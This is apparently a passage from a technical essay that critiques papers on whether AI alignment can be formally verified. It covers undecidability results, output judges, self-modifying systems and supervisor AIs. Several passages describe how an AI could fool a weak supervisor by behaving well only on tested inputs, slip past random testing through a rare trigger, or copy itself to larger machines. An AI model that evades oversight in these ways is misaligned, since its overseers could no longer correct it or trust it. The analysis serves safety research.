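This AI needs enough time and memory to run V. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that real computers are finite, but argue that checking one computer takes a much bigger one, which takes a still bigger one to check, and so on. This is less of a problem for a whitelist. The decision program might give S one second to answer, while the designers can spend a month vetting S on a large cluster, so S can't run the verifier on itself. The designers also don't need a bigger computer to check the verifier, because the brute-force decider is only a few lines long and a person can prove it correct.

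### Does Rice's theorem cover intelligence and safety?

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes how Alfonseca and co-authors use Rice's theorem. He defines a trait as any set of Turing machines, and a syntactic trait as one that is not a semantic property. Rice's theorem doesn't cover syntactic traits.

Non-trivial traits that include a time limit are syntactic, and Fox suspects that intelligence is one of them. He argues that if ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, people would probably think it less intelligent, however good the answers were. If intelligence does include a time limit, Rice's theorem does not support Alfonseca and co-authors' conclusion that recognizing intelligent machines is undecidable.

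Fox is right about the theorem, but he also proves that a syntactic trait can be undecidable. For example, "returns 1 on some input and has at least 100 lines of code" is syntactic, since a shorter program without the trait can compute the same function. But we can add unused lines to any short program, so an algorithm that decides this trait would determine whether an arbitrary program ever returns 1.

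A time limit therefore makes influence decidable if it is fixed, but not if it grows with the input, although the question is syntactic in Fox's sense in both cases.

Fox also shows that combining semantic traits with "and" or "or" produces another semantic trait, which is undecidable unless it is trivial. A decidable test must therefore include a requirement about how a program works. Security types do this by accepting or rejecting a program based on the form of its commands.

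### Requiring the system to halt

Melo and colleagues propose designing AI systems so that they always halt. An ordinary neural network already halts, because each layer performs a fixed amount of computation. If its input has L bits, a computer can check all 2ᴸ inputs. They describe this check as "decidable, though untractable".

Loops can remove the guarantee that a computation will stop. A language model that generates text until it produces an end-of-text token might never produce one, so developers limit the number of tokens. An agent that calls the model repeatedly has the same problem. Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that stops the whole agent or a built-in mechanism that eventually forces the model into a final state. They also suggest penalizing the agent for running too long, which encourages it to stop but doesn't guarantee that it will.

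Melo and colleagues claim that once halting is decidable for a class of systems, alignment and other properties become decidable too, but this is not true in general. A subroutine that takes an input n and simulates a Turing machine M for n steps always halts, yet no algorithm can decide, for every M, whether the subroutine ever returns 1. Their example is decidable because its inputs also have a fixed length.

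Even then, checking every input may take far too long. They acknowledge this and suggest keeping the number of possible inputs near 2⁸⁰ instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A computer that checks a billion inputs per second would need about 38 million years to check 2⁸⁰, and a million such computers would need 38 years. An 80-bit input holds only ten characters of ordinary text.

Melo and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the search. A second program, the judge, checks whether each of the model's outputs is acceptable, and the system returns a safe default if it isn't. This works for any model that always halts, and nobody has to analyze the model.

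The judge could guarantee non-influence by comparing D(x, S(x)) with D(x, d) and substituting d whenever they differ. This has the same result as secure multi-execution and the same drawback, which is that a veto would never take effect.

Melo and colleagues also propose building systems from parts proved aligned, using only operations that preserve alignment. Some properties do combine this way. For example, if two subroutines never return 1, then a program that returns 1 only when one of them does will never return 1 either. For neural networks, their worked example is that stacking layers preserves halting, but they don't show that it preserves alignment.

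### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds that finite, halting systems don't solve the problem, relying on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about statements in first-order logic, where "for every" and "there is" refer to individual objects. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with some relations between them, such as a group of people and a list of who points at whom. Consider this statement:

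Everyone points at exactly one person, no two people point at the same person, and there is someone at whom nobody points.

For a group of three people, a computer can try every way of pointing and find that the statement is always false. It is false for every other finite group too, because n people who point at n different people leave nobody out. But it can be true for an infinite group, if person 0 points at person 1, person 1 points at person 2, and so on. So to show that it is false for every finite group, we need an argument that covers all sizes at once.

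Trakhtenbrot proved that no decider can determine whether an arbitrary statement is true in every finite structure. The proof takes a Turing machine M and writes a statement about moments in time and cells on M's tape:

1. The moments follow one another in a line, starting with a first moment, and so do the cells.
2. At the first moment, M is in its starting state with its input on the tape.
3. Each later moment follows from the one before by M's rules.
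4. At some moment, M has halted.

Some finite structure satisfies all four conditions exactly when M halts. An algorithm that decides whether every finite structure violates at least one of these conditions would therefore solve the halting problem. As with influence, a search can eventually find a finite structure in which a safety property fails, if one exists, but no procedure can always confirm that none exists.

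In Gumbau Mezquita's argument, the finite structures represent hardware configurations. He accepts that a computer can check any one configuration by exhaustive search. But no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary safety property holds on every possible finite configuration.

Vetting a subroutine S for one deployed machine doesn't require this. The designers can limit S to, say, one gigabyte of memory, and then they only have to consider what S can do with that much. The limit still works if someone later moves the system to a larger computer.

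Trakhtenbrot's theorem does apply when a company wants one guarantee for computers of every size, but it rules out only a general method. For example, if a decision program never uses S's answer, one short proof covers every size.

For a single fixed configuration, Gumbau Mezquita's results support intractability rather than undecidability. He argues that the safety of a self-improving AI has to be stated in a logic so expressive that checking a statement is PSPACE-hard. He compares this to chess, where a computer could in principle find the best move in every position, but no computer can examine all of the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. He also claims that if P differs from PSPACE, some of these statements take exponential time to check, but that assumption rules out only polynomial time.

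### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita argues that AI needs a guarantee for all finite configurations because a system that modifies itself could turn into any of them. On a computer with fixed memory, though, self-modification doesn't make the question undecidable. The program's code is part of that memory, so it counts among the s bits of state, and the system has at most 2ˢ configurations however often it rewrites itself. This changes if the system can copy itself to larger computers, because then s has no fixed limit.

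He also models self-modification as a rule, Φ, that turns the text of one program into the text of the next. Under certain conditions, he proves that no algorithm can determine whether a program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. This is Rice's theorem applied to a new property. He concludes that even when we know the current program is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be.

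That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, and his own example is a counterexample. In the example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and Φ changes each program so that it runs forever on every input except 0. A safe program therefore always becomes unsafe. If we know the current program is safe, we can answer "no" without any computation. The undecidable question is whether the current program is safe.

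The conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose Φ treats the program's answer on input 0 as the description of a machine M, and produces a new program that runs forever on input n if M halts within n steps. Even if we know the first program is safe, the second is safe only if M never halts, and no decider can determine in general whether a machine halts.

Designers of a whitelist can avoid such rules by preventing a whitelisted subroutine from changing its code, or by vetting each new version before the decision program uses it. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if a system keeps running while someone checks its new version, it acts without any guarantee during the check. The decision program can solve this by using the default until the check is finished.

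He raises a similar objection to having one AI supervise another. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the AI will miss some violations, while one strong enough to catch them all is as hard to verify as the AI. But he assumes the weak supervisor sees only the AI's answers on a limited set of inputs, so an AI could behave well on those inputs and badly on all the others.

This is a good argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to a supervisor that checks proofs. Such a supervisor can be far simpler than the AI that wrote the proofs.

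### Soundness, completeness and tractability

Agarwal presents the problem as a choice among three properties of a verification method:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every aligned system, with a guarantee that covers all inputs.
- **Tractability:** it runs in time polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal argues that a method can have any two of these but not all three, and gives two theorems as reasons.

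Agarwal's first theorem is that a sound and complete method can't be tractable. This follows from NP-hardness for ReLU networks, assuming P differs from NP, and from Rice's theorem for Turing-complete systems. Agarwal adds that deployed language models are not Turing-complete, so NP-hardness is the limit that applies to them. Of the papers in this section, Agarwal's most directly supports intractability as the limit for real systems.

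The second theorem is that a sound and tractable method can't be complete, because it can test only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that takes an input x between 0 and 1 and returns 1 when x is greater than a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers unless someone tests an input between them. Agarwal concludes that no amount of computing power can distinguish the two classifiers without such a test.

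But the verification methods in Agarwal's definition receive the system itself, so they can read θ and compare it with 0.05. The second theorem describes black-box access, so it doesn't apply to designers who have the code. The first theorem is enough on its own to support the claim that no method can have all three properties.

An earlier version of the paper used "generality" where the May 2026 version has "completeness". It also included another barrier, that a system's behavior does not determine its internal goals. For example, reordering the 512 units in one layer of a network can give about 10¹¹⁶⁶ versions that behave identically. This barrier doesn't affect non-influence, which depends only on the answers S gives.

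### Does limiting the inputs make verification fast?

Agarwal claims that verification can be both sound and tractable if it covers only a bounded region of inputs. This seems to conflict with the statement, in the proof of the first theorem, that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete even on bounded regions. The networks in Sälzer and Lange's hardness proof take only inputs between 0 and 1.

The two statements are compatible only if the fast method is allowed to end without an answer. One round of bound propagation takes polynomial time and never certifies a false property, but it may fail to prove a true one, even inside the bounded region.

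Agarwal's experiment shows this kind of failure. The network had two inputs and 32 ReLU units, and Agarwal trained it to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Interval bounds proved this for a square that covered 49% of the region, but not for squares that covered 64% or more. For the whole region, they guaranteed only that the output was at least 0.0002.

Agarwal treats the result as confirmation of the second theorem, but the result has at least two simpler explanations. Interval bounds are often loose, and the property may be false somewhere in the region, since the network was correct on only 95% of the grid points in a test.

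An exact check could settle which explanation is right. For a network with two inputs and 32 units, checking every linear region requires solving at most 529 small linear programs, which can be done quickly. The 49% figure therefore reflects a limit of one quick method, and neither of Agarwal's theorems prevents an exact answer for this network.

### Finite horizons

Nayebi avoids undecidability by checking only the first H steps of an agent's behavior, where H is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. An agent counts as safe if the probability that it does something catastrophic within those steps is exactly zero. He calls this bounded case a "decidable island" and claims that a randomized algorithm can decide it in polynomial time.

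The algorithm simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to each result to protect privacy, and estimates how often the agent fails. It reports "safe" if the estimate is below 1/4. With enough simulations, an agent that does something catastrophic in one run in ten would almost always pass.

Running more simulations can't prove that the probability of a catastrophe is exactly zero. Suppose the environment picks random values for the variables of a logical formula, and the agent does something catastrophic if those values make the formula true. Each run takes only a few steps. The probability of a catastrophe is zero exactly when no values make the formula true, so a fast randomized algorithm for deciding whether the agent is safe would also decide satisfiability. The problem is decidable because the horizon is finite, but it is probably still intractable.

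The method could work if designers accepted a small risk. If about 6.9 million simulations run without the added noise produced no failures, designers could be 99.9% confident that the risk is below one in a million. Like any random testing, this would offer little protection against an attacker who knows a rare trigger.

In Nayebi's result, "tractable" also assumes that designers have a program that simulates the agent's environment and a way to recognize every catastrophic behavior. Nobody has either for an agent that acts in the world.

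### Is specification the main obstacle?

Designers can't prove a property they can't state, however quickly proofs can be found. Even if P equaled NP, proving that an AI will never harm anyone would require a formal definition of harm and a reliable model of the world. For broad goals such as alignment, this is a strong argument that specification is the first obstacle.

The papers on computational limits largely support it. Melo and colleagues assume that a judge already exists and concede that defining one is the main practical difficulty. Agarwal says that ensuring a bounded region covers the inputs a system will actually receive is harder than the verification.

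Nayebi's main proposal is an agent with five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing its task. His guarantees depend on how accurately the agent has learned to measure each goal, and he regards this as the main remaining problem.

Fox separates the problem into stages. People first have to agree on what they want from intelligent machines, then state it precisely enough for a machine to interpret, and only then can they ask whether a machine complies. On the second stage he quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that everything is vaguer than we realize until we try to make it precise. Fox suggests that machines might learn what people want by observing them, so that nobody has to write it all down. But a proof would still need a precise statement and would depend on whether the machine had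 learned the right one.

Non-influence largely avoids this obstacle, because designers can state it without defining harm or modeling the world. They must still define the set X of admissible inputs. For a controller that reads five sensors, they can give a range for each sensor, but nobody has a formal definition of the texts that users might plausibly write to a language model.
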